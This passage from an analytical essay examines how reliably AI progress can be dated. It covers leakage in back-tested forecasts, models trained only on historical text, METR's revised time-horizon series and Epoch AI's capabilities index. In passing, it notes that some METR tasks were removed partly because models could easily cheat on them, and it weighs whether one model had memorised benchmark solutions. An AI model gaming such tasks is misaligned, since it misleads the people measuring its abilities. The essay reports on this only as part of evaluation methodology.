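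Zhang and Stadie model leakage as a pull towards the outcome:

Forecast = (1 − w) × (honest forecast) + w × (outcome)

The weight w runs from 0 for no leakage to 1 for a memorised answer. Leakage shrinks the forecast error to 1 − w times its original size, so the squared error falls by the fraction 1 − (1 − w)². When w is 0.5, the Brier score falls by 75 percent, which is three-quarters of the distortion a fully memorised answer would cause.

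By the same formula, using information from after the forecast date makes the lead time look longer. Suppose the honest forecast for a December event is 5 percent in January and rises by 5 points a month, and the reading rule raises an alarm at 50 percent. The honest forecast reaches 50 percent in October, two months before the event. If w is 0.3, the back-tested forecast is 30 percent plus 0.7 times the honest forecast. It passes 50 percent in June, when the honest forecast is 30 percent, so the apparent lead time is six months.

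Leakage also hides false alarms. If an event did not happen, its outcome is 0, and the same weight lowers a leak-free forecast of 60 percent to 42 percent, so the back-test does not show the alarm that a real forecaster would have raised.

The distortion is greatest for surprising events with a lot of later coverage, which are also the events for which people most want to know whether there was a warning. If an honest forecaster gave an event a 10 percent chance and it happened, a weight of 0.5 reduces the squared error by 0.61. If the honest forecast was 90 percent, the reduction is less than 0.01.

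Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to estimate how much leakage lowers a model's error. An analyst can look for a sudden jump in error at the model's cutoff, since background knowledge should fade gradually, or compare the model with a similar one whose training data ended earlier. Suppose the first model's error rises from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, and the earlier model's error rises from 0.17 to 0.20 on the same questions. Leakage then accounts for 0.05 of the 0.08 rise, and the first model's corrected error before the cutoff is 0.17. The comparison works only if fresher background knowledge helps both models equally.

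Both methods detected leakage that Zhang and Stadie had planted in test models. Among leading commercial models, they found one clear jump at a cutoff and no significant leakage at the cutoffs of five others that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison. Zhang and Stadie conclude that researchers need not discard back-tests, whereas Li and colleagues recommend avoiding questions from before the cutoff altogether. Adjusting for leakage may be good enough for comparing average scores. It is much less useful for measuring lead time, which often depends on the date of a single alarm, because an average correction cannot show when a model without leakage would have raised that alarm.

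### Models trained only on old text

Fischhoff recommended using judges who don't know the outcome. Such judges are hard to find for famous events, but a language model trained only on text from before the event might replace them.

Several groups have built such models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models of this kind, describes two English families with recent cutoffs. TiMaGPT has twelve models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, trained on news and old versions of Wikipedia articles. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Others have much earlier cutoffs. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, and Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

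Later information is hard to keep out of old books because libraries add stamps and catalogue notes, and editors add introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues removed library marks, web addresses and publishers' details, and built their model's vocabulary from the old text alone. Levine and colleagues found that older scanning software makes so many mistakes that a model learns from its output only 30 percent as efficiently as from human transcriptions. Newer AI-based software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

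A model trained only to continue old text must still learn to answer questions, and the usual training examples come from modern people or AI systems. Luo and colleagues took the answers from historical documents and rejected any answer with words that were neither in the source nor on a short list of common words. Claude Opus, a modern model, still wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked for anachronisms. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie learned the modern habit of answering in lists.

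To test a cutoff, researchers measure how surprising a model finds descriptions of dated events:

Surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ (length of the text in bytes)

Luo and colleagues measured language models' surprise at descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on historical text had higher surprise scores for events after their cutoffs, while the modern Llama 3.1's scores changed little across the centuries. Talkie's scores also rose after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s.

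A rise in average surprise does not rule out individual leaks. Talkie correctly names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Surprise may also rise because later descriptions use unfamiliar words. Researchers therefore also need to test models on particular events. *Reading or Remembering?* prompts a model with only a date and asks for the outcome, which could come only from later text. It also compares successive versions of a model with different cutoffs. These tests are still limited, because a single year of economic data contains too few varied outcomes to show whether a model has memorized particular quarters.

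The models are also weak. TypewriterLM answered 27.9 percent of questions correctly on ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions where guessing would score about 25 percent. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6 percent. Some of this difference comes from questions that depend on modern knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap between talkie and an otherwise identical model trained on web text fell by about half.

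If a clean model gave a high probability to something that later happened, that would be evidence that the public record supported the forecast. A failure would be much weaker evidence that the record didn't support it, since an expert that year might have learned more from the same material. One success could also be luck, because many questions from the same period depend on a single event, such as an election. For that reason, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters from several starting dates.

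A model's forecast also doesn't measure what people expected at the time. Books make up about 99 percent of TypewriterLM's training text, most of it from the nineteenth century, so its picture of 1913 draws little on that year's newspapers and not at all on private letters. The yearly versions of ChronoGPT are closer to the period that matters for AI, but they too are trained on text that their builders could collect. At best, they could help date when the public could have read a warning, but not when insiders could have seen it.

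## 2025–2026: Successive versions of METR's time-horizon series

Since March 2025, METR has published a widely followed series of time horizons for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. METR has revised the series three times by changing the tasks or the calculation, and each revision changed either the models' scores or the apparent speed of progress. Enough of the old figures survive to reconstruct what readers saw at the time.

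### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks, and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody attempted a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help.

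Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Longer tasks are generally harder for models too, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. A March 2026 research note from METR gives the formula:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h the formula gives 50 percent, so h is the time horizon. A larger β makes the curve steeper. METR also reports the length at which the curve passes 80 percent:

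80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon h is just under 12 hours and the 80% horizon is 1 hour 10 minutes, which gives a slope β of about 0.6. The predicted success rate on two-hour tasks is therefore about 74%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. When models complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, so it isn't 50% on each one. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

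### From 170 tasks to 228

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, but the rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11 percent of the longer trend. A careful reader that spring would have assumed a doubling time of seven months while allowing that it might be shorter.

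On 29 January 2026 METR (2026) released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1. METR removed 15 tasks, changed 53 and added 73, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Many of the changed or removed tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy for a model to cheat on. The number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different testing software, and re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

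A month earlier, Epoch AI had copied METR's figures into a study of whether AI progress had accelerated, and its page preserves them. These are horizons in minutes:

| Model | Epoch AI's copy, December 2025 | Old version, as METR listed it in January 2026 | New version, January 2026 | Change between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
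| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 91 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 | 173 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The first two columns both give the old version, but the values in METR's January comparison differ slightly from those in Epoch AI's December copy, by 3 minutes for o3 and 11 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

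Most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error. GPT-5's new estimate of 214 minutes, for example, is within its old range of 68 to 281. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is an exception, because its new estimate of 3.6 minutes is below its old range of 4.0 to 16.1.

The testing software made some difference. When METR ran the old tasks on the new software, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. But when METR tested three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, each model's horizon was nearly the same. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

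### Old models' scores and the growth rate

The revision lowered the oldest models in the table and raised the newer ones, so growth between them looks faster. For any two models,

Doubling time = days between their releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

OpenAI released GPT-5 877 days after the first GPT-4. Changing one score at a time shows how much each matters:

| GPT-4's horizon | GPT-5's horizon | Doubling time |
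|---|---|---|
| 5.4 minutes (old) | 138 minutes (old) | 188 days |
| 3.5 minutes (new) | 138 minutes (old) | 165 days |
| 3.5 minutes (new) | 214 minutes (new) | 148 days |

Slightly more than half of the change comes from rescoring GPT-4, a model that was almost three years old by then. METR's own estimates use all the leading models in each period:

| Models included | Doubling time, old version | Doubling time, new version |
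|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run growth rate hardly changed. METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the long-run trend line still starts from their old scores. For models since 2023, however, the estimated growth in time horizons rose from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8, or from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold.

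METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the series now measures a slightly different quantity. In that respect, the revision resembles the 1996 change in American price weights more than it resembles most economic revisions, which result from late reports and measurement errors.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting on 14 January, two weeks before the revision, that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5's release to the end of 2026 at the old post-2023 rate gives 26 hours, close to the prediction. The same extrapolation with the new version's horizon and growth rate gives 45 hours, although no new model had come out in between to justify the difference. By early March Cotra, who had since joined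 METR, considered the forecast much too low because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

### The correction of 3 March 2026

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the series on 20 February. On 25 February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". On 3 March, METR corrected a calculation error, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

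The mistake was in the regularization, which penalizes extreme parameter values in a statistical model. METR's fit included a penalty that grew with the square of the curve's slope, and this made every curve slightly too flat. Strong models pass most of the tasks, so few results show where their success rate falls below 50 percent. For these models, a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. For weak models, the same penalty usually made the horizon too short. The error had affected every figure in the series since March 2025, but it mattered little until models' horizons approached the length of the longest tasks.

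The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, so the figure mentioned on Coast FM was at most about 15 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320 in January, then fell to about 294 (4.9 hours), so a reader who compared only the December and late March figures would have missed both changes.

A rule with a threshold of 12 hours would very probably have given a signal in February, but the corrected estimate fell one minute short of that threshold. On the corrected figures, the first signal came on 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of probably 16 hours or more. The February signal still belongs in the rule's record, although the series no longer contains the estimate that would have triggered it.

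### New tasks in November 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

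The doubling time is about 110 days, which is shorter than January's figure for models since 2023 (131 days) but longer than its figure for models since 2024 (89 days). Progress therefore seems to have sped up or slowed down depending on which figure is used for comparison. Doubling times are comparable only if they cover similar periods and tasks. For the same reason, 27 hours on the new tasks and 16 hours on the old ones should not be used to calculate a growth rate.

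Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives the original chart's doubling time as four months instead of seven. Four months is close to the post-2023 rate in METR's January 2026 version. A historian who relied on this article would wrongly conclude that four months was the chart's headline rate in March 2025.

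The new horizons also provide little evidence about how models perform on work that is hard to grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Uncertainties that no revision has settled

The March 2026 research note from METR recalculates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in several reasonable ways, all from the same test runs:

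| Calculation | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Assuming a pass on every task under 15 minutes | About 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusting for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Better results on short tasks cut the model's 50% horizon by a quarter because of how the logistic curve fits the data. A logistic curve implies that a strong model almost never fails a very easy task. When the model does fail a few, the whole fitted curve flattens and the 50% point moves to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply, which shortens the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

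The private-task figure leaves out the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. This changes the horizon by no more than 10 percent for most models, but lowers Claude Opus 4.6's by 40 percent, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a group of five research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of these tasks, which Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. This could mean that the solutions were in its training data, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks and thinks the scores are probably genuine, since the model is unusually good at optimisation problems of this kind. If so, the 12-hour figure is legitimate, although nearly five hours of it depend on the RE-Bench tasks.

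The task lengths are approximate. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models, rely most on researchers' estimates, because people had successfully completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January version under timed conditions. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29 percent of tasks in the whole set lack usable human times.

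These errors do not cancel out at the top of the range, because the longest estimates of task length are more likely to be too high, just as the Noise Agency's highest first figures usually were. According to the note, correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though anything from no reduction to 60 percent was possible.

Other corrections raise the estimates instead. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, which probably understates the difficulty of tasks that many professionals fail. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, also counted the failures, horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

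The same analysis found that the doubling time is much less sensitive, changing by less than 10 percent in every variation. Multiplying all task lengths by the same factor multiplies all horizons by that factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. This is reassuring about errors in human timing, but January's revision had already shortened the post-2023 doubling time by 21 percent, mostly by changing which tasks were used. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people. If it had, hard tasks would look too short compared with easy ones, and the measured growth rate would be wrong.

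Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal ratios of human time represent equal progress. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

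Their result may also help explain why GPT-4's scores changed so much in January. If success rates barely fall between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, small changes in a model's results can greatly shift the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Most of the early scores that anchor the growth rate since 2023 lie in this range.

### From a model's release to its published horizon

METR cannot publish a horizon until it has tested the model, which takes at least one to two weeks. METR keeps a log of when it added each model, and Epoch AI's page gives most of the release dates:

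| Model | Release | Horizon added | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 day |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
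| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |

Testing takes at least a week, so when METR publishes a figure on a model's release day, it must have had access to the model earlier. METR's staff could therefore see the results for o3 and GPT-5 before the public could. GPT-5's entry in the log is dated the day before the model's release, but METR's policy is to publish horizons only for public models, so the release date, 7 August, is the safer estimate of when the public could first see the figure.

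METR does not publish a time horizon for every model. As of May 2026, it had published none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If an unmeasured model is the first to pass a threshold, the crossing appears in the series only when a later, measured model passes it.

### When did AI pass two hours?

Suppose a reading rule gives a signal when METR first publishes a horizon of at least two hours. Grok 4 came close in July 2025, at about 110 minutes. GPT-5 passed the threshold at 137 minutes, and the signal dates from 7 August, when the model was released and METR published the figure.

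The January 2026 version moves the crossing back to 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, because o3's horizon is now 121 minutes. At the time, readers saw a figure of about an hour and a half. The results for higher thresholds are different again:

| Threshold | Release of the first model to pass it, old version | First published measurement above it | Release of the first model to pass it, January 2026 version |
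|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7 August 2025 (GPT-5) | 7 August 2025 | 16 April 2025 (o3) |
| 3 hours | 24 November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 19 December 2025 | 7 August 2025 (GPT-5) |
| 4 hours | 24 November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 19 December 2025 | 24 November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) |

For an event in February 2026, for example, using the January version would add 113 days to the apparent lead time of the two-hour signal. For the three-hour threshold, the gap is 134 days. Faster testing of Claude Opus 4.5 could have removed 25 of those days, but removing the other 109 would have required a better first estimate for GPT-5. For the four-hour threshold, the date was not revised, and the whole 25-day gap came from the delay in testing.

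Lowering o3's estimate by just 1 percent would also move the two-hour crossing from April back to August. The March correction could have done this. So would the 119-minute horizon that the same METR post gives o3 on the new tasks, in a separate comparison of its testing software. The margin of error for o3, from 74 to 201 minutes, is far too wide to show whether its horizon exceeds two hours.

A more cautious rule would require the lower end of a model's range to exceed two hours. No model met that condition in the old version, where even Claude Opus 4.5's range started at 110 minutes. The additional long tasks narrowed that range and raised its lower end to 170 minutes, while GPT-5's was 117, just below the threshold. The cautious rule was therefore first met on 29 January 2026, nearly six months after the simple one, and only because METR had revised the series.

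## 2025–2026: When the 2024 acceleration in AI progress could be read

Several analyses published since late 2025 have found that AI progress sped up in 2024, though they disagree about the month. The first published hint came only in March 2025. Part of the delay arose because a change of pace shows only in the models released after it (the end-of-sample problem). Most of the evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose past values have changed.

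### How Epoch AI calculates the index

Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* connects them:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

This is a sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

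| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Epoch AI points out on the index's page that scores near 0 or 100 percent are a poor guide to which model is more capable. On ARC-AGI, the formula treats a rise from 97 to 99 percent as about 5 points of capability and a rise from 49 to 51 percent as less than half a point. A few errors in a benchmark's answer key can therefore greatly affect the best models' capability scores.

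Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Epoch AI estimates them together by finding the values that best fit the scores it has collected. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, these scores now come from 41 benchmarks. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks show which benchmarks are harder, so Epoch AI can compare models that were never tested on the same one. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

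The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any of the expected scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Because one calculation produces all the values, a new result can change an old model's capability score. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that this can happen even to models with no new data. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose capability is fixed at 130, scored 73 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. That puts the benchmark's difficulty 10 points below Claude's capability, at 120. If an old model scored 50 percent on the same benchmark, its capability equals the difficulty, so it is also 120.

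Then a new model comes out, and its results on other benchmarks put it at 140. It scores only 80 percent on this benchmark, which implies a difficulty of about 126. If both pieces of evidence get equal weight, the difficulty estimate becomes 123. The old model gains 3 points, although nobody has retested it.

### The index in December 2025 and September 2026

Epoch AI published full tables of the index with two of its analyses of the acceleration. The Epoch AI table of December 2025 and the Epoch AI table of 1 September 2026 give these scores, with 90 percent ranges in brackets:

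| Model | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT-13B | 72.9 (40–89) | 82.3 (68–91) |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 (94–125) | 122.6 (117–126) |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 (115–133) | 126.2 (121–130) |
| o3-pro | 148.8 (147–154) | 147.5 (146–151) |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (149–157) | 153.3 (152–155) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 (152–158) | 153.1 (151–155) |

The leading models' scores changed by only about a point, but that was enough for GPT-5.2 to overtake Gemini 3 Pro. Some weak models' scores changed much more. Llama 3-70B gained 3.4 points, which is still small compared with its 31-point range in December.

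Small revisions can also move the date of a signal. In the December table, the first model above 148 is o3-pro, released on 10 June 2025. In the September table, o3-pro is below 148, and the first model above that threshold is GPT-5, released on 7 August. A revision of 1.2 points therefore moves the crossing by 58 days.

The tables also used different rules for including models. The standard index leaves out models from before 2023 and requires at least four benchmark scores. For the December analysis, Epoch AI included models from as early as December 2021, some with only three scores. It found that adding the older models barely changed the rankings (the largest change was five places), so most of the differences between the tables probably come from nine months of new results.

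One discrepancy has a different cause. The December table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro once, dated 24 May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The September table lists two versions, one from May 2024 with a score of 127.2 and one from 24 September 2024 with a score of 132.7. The December score therefore seems to belong to the later version, which would make the entry's date four months too early. This matters because the entry was one of the 17 record-setting models Epoch AI used to calculate the date of the acceleration.

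### April or September 2024?

Ho and colleagues first dated the 2024 acceleration in November 2025, in the paper that introduced the index's method. Epoch AI dated it again in December with a longer series. Epoch AI took a different approach in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) and updated the result in a September 2026 analysis.

| Published | When growth changed | Later growth ÷ earlier growth |
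|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| December 2025 | 8 April 2024 | 1.85 |
| April 2026 | With the first reasoning models | About 2 to 3 |
| September 2026 | September 2024 | About 2.2 |

The 2025 analyses used a line with one bend. For each of 5,000 possible dates, Epoch AI fitted two straight segments that met there, then chose the date with the smallest total squared error. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with the record score growing by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after.

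The date of the bend is uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data, the 90 percent range for the date ran from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The evidence that there was a bend was stronger. The bent line did better than a single straight line in 80 to 90 percent of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity.

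The wrong date for Gemini 1.5 Pro had a modest effect. Correcting it to September 2024 makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet a record-setter in June. The same method then puts the bend in mid-May instead of early April, with growth just under twice as fast after the bend as before it.

Ho and colleagues got a similar answer on data from 2023 onward, although their chart's caption gives March instead of April. When they added the sparser results from earlier years, the estimated speed-up fell to about 1.7 times and its date moved to mid-2024.

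The 2026 analyses allow for a sudden jump as well as a change of slope. They fit one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. In the September 2026 data, the best reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and the best other models by 6.

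This difference in method explains much of the disagreement over the date. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other line is at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. A bent line cannot jump, so it has to steepen before September to reach the higher scores. The two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. An abrupt change in September could therefore look like a bend several months before any reasoning model was on sale.

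In the April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later scores. It first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of maths problems.

Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. If progress sped up gradually, the acceleration has no single start date. The comparison is also quasi-real-time, because it uses 2026 scores throughout, and no forecaster in June 2024 could have known that reasoning models would soon need a separate trend line.

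### Three months in simulations, more than a year in practice

Ho and colleagues also simulated how soon their method could detect an acceleration. They generated ten years of artificial models and benchmarks, in which benchmark difficulty rose steadily and model capability suddenly began to grow faster. A typical run had 600 models, each tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Using only the resulting scores, the method fitted a line with one bend and reported an acceleration if growth after the bend was at least twice as fast as before.

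With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of pace after two to three months. The size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time, but raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27 percent faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

This speed came with false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there is a 20 percent chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling, then by Bayes' rule an alarm raises that chance to only 40 percent. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

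In practice, the wait was much longer. The November 2025 paper came out about 20 months after the acceleration began in April 2024 and 14 months after the first reasoning models. Even then, the measured speed-up was 1.95 times, just below the paper's own threshold of 2, so the index had still given no signal.

The simulations assume that somebody is already running the index and that every score is available at once, but nobody had such an index in 2024. Real record-setting models are also rare. Between March 2023 and June 2024, only five models set a record in the September 2026 table, and a couple of unusual scores among so few can create or hide a bend.

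METR published an earlier hint of the acceleration in March 2025, 11 months after the April 2024 bend and six months after the first reasoning models. Its paper on time horizons suggested that the time they took to double might have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, a speed-up of 1.75 times.

Dating the warning to April 2024 would therefore overstate the lead time by at least 11 months, or by about 20 months for someone who relied on the ECI alone.

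### What the index could have shown in 2024

The ECI cannot be tested in real time because there are no vintages from 2024. Even a quasi-real-time test relies heavily on later knowledge. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 came out after 8 April 2024, so the scores of early models may depend partly on tests that nobody could have run then. GPT-5, one of the two models that fix the scale, did not come out until August 2025.

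With those limits in mind, the September 2026 table can be cut off at earlier dates. Epoch AI starts its trend with GPT-4, which it considers the first leading model in the data. These are the models that set a record between then and the end of 2024:

| Model | Released | Score | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
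| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |

A straight line through the five models released by June 2024 rises by 2.3 points a year. Adding the two models released later that year raises the estimate to 8.4. The scatter around the lines gives 90 percent ranges of −0.5 to 5.1 for June and 1.9 to 14.9 for December. Because these ranges overlap, the two growth rates alone do not establish an acceleration.

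Errors in the scores add to the uncertainty. The June estimate would be a rise of 6.9 points a year if GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its range, and a fall of 1.0 point a year if it were at the top.

A rule for detecting a bend in the trend could have raised an alarm as early as June 2024. The record rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 3.5 points in the next 16 weeks. But the uncertainty range for Claude 3 Opus is nearly 7 points wide, so a reader in June could not have known whether the alarm was false, and the simulations suggest that false alarms would have been common.

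Comparing each new record with a forecast from the June line is more informative. The forecast depends heavily on where the line starts, so the table below also gives one based on the December 2025 data, which go back to December 2021. That second forecast leaves out the misdated Gemini score. The 90 percent forecast ranges are based on the scatter around each line.

| | Starting with GPT-4 | Starting in December 2021 |
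|---|---|---|
| Growth up to June 2024, points a year | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| Forecast for 12 September 2024 | 129 (126–133) | 132 (123–141) |
| Score of o1-mini | 136.6 | 136.4 |
| Forecast for 17 December 2024 | 130 (126–134) | 134 (125–143) |
| Score of o1 | 142.7 | 142.3 |

In the forecast based on the shorter history, o1-mini was already well outside the forecast range, so the acceleration would have been readable in September 2024. In the forecast based on the longer history, o1-mini and o1 were both within the range. o3's record in April 2025 was the first outside it, by less than half a point.

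Epoch AI's forecast range for non-reasoning models gives a date in between. It allows for errors in the scores as well as scatter, though it uses models up to February 2025. In mid-September 2024 the range was 127 to 138, which includes o1-mini's score. By mid-December it was 129 to 139, and o1 scored clearly above that.

The three dates when the acceleration could be read, September 2024, December 2024 and April 2025, come from nearly the same scores. They differ by seven months mainly because of which models were chosen for the earlier trend. Adding one more model to the shorter history, LLaMA-65B from three weeks before GPT-4, raises the estimated growth up to June 2024 from 2.3 to 9.3 points a year. It also makes the scatter so wide that no later score stands out. An analyst who chose the starting point after seeing the result could put the warning almost anywhere in that period, or find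 none.

Readers at the time would probably have been less certain than this test suggests. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the range for GPT-4's score narrowed from 18 points to 9. An index calculated in 2024 from fewer benchmarks would have had even wider ranges.

### Did the measuring scale change?

The acceleration appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizons, but this agreement may not confirm that it was real, because the two measures may share a fault. Both use older, easier tasks at the bottom of the scale and newer, longer ones at the top. If the newer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress will appear to speed up when the leading models reach them.

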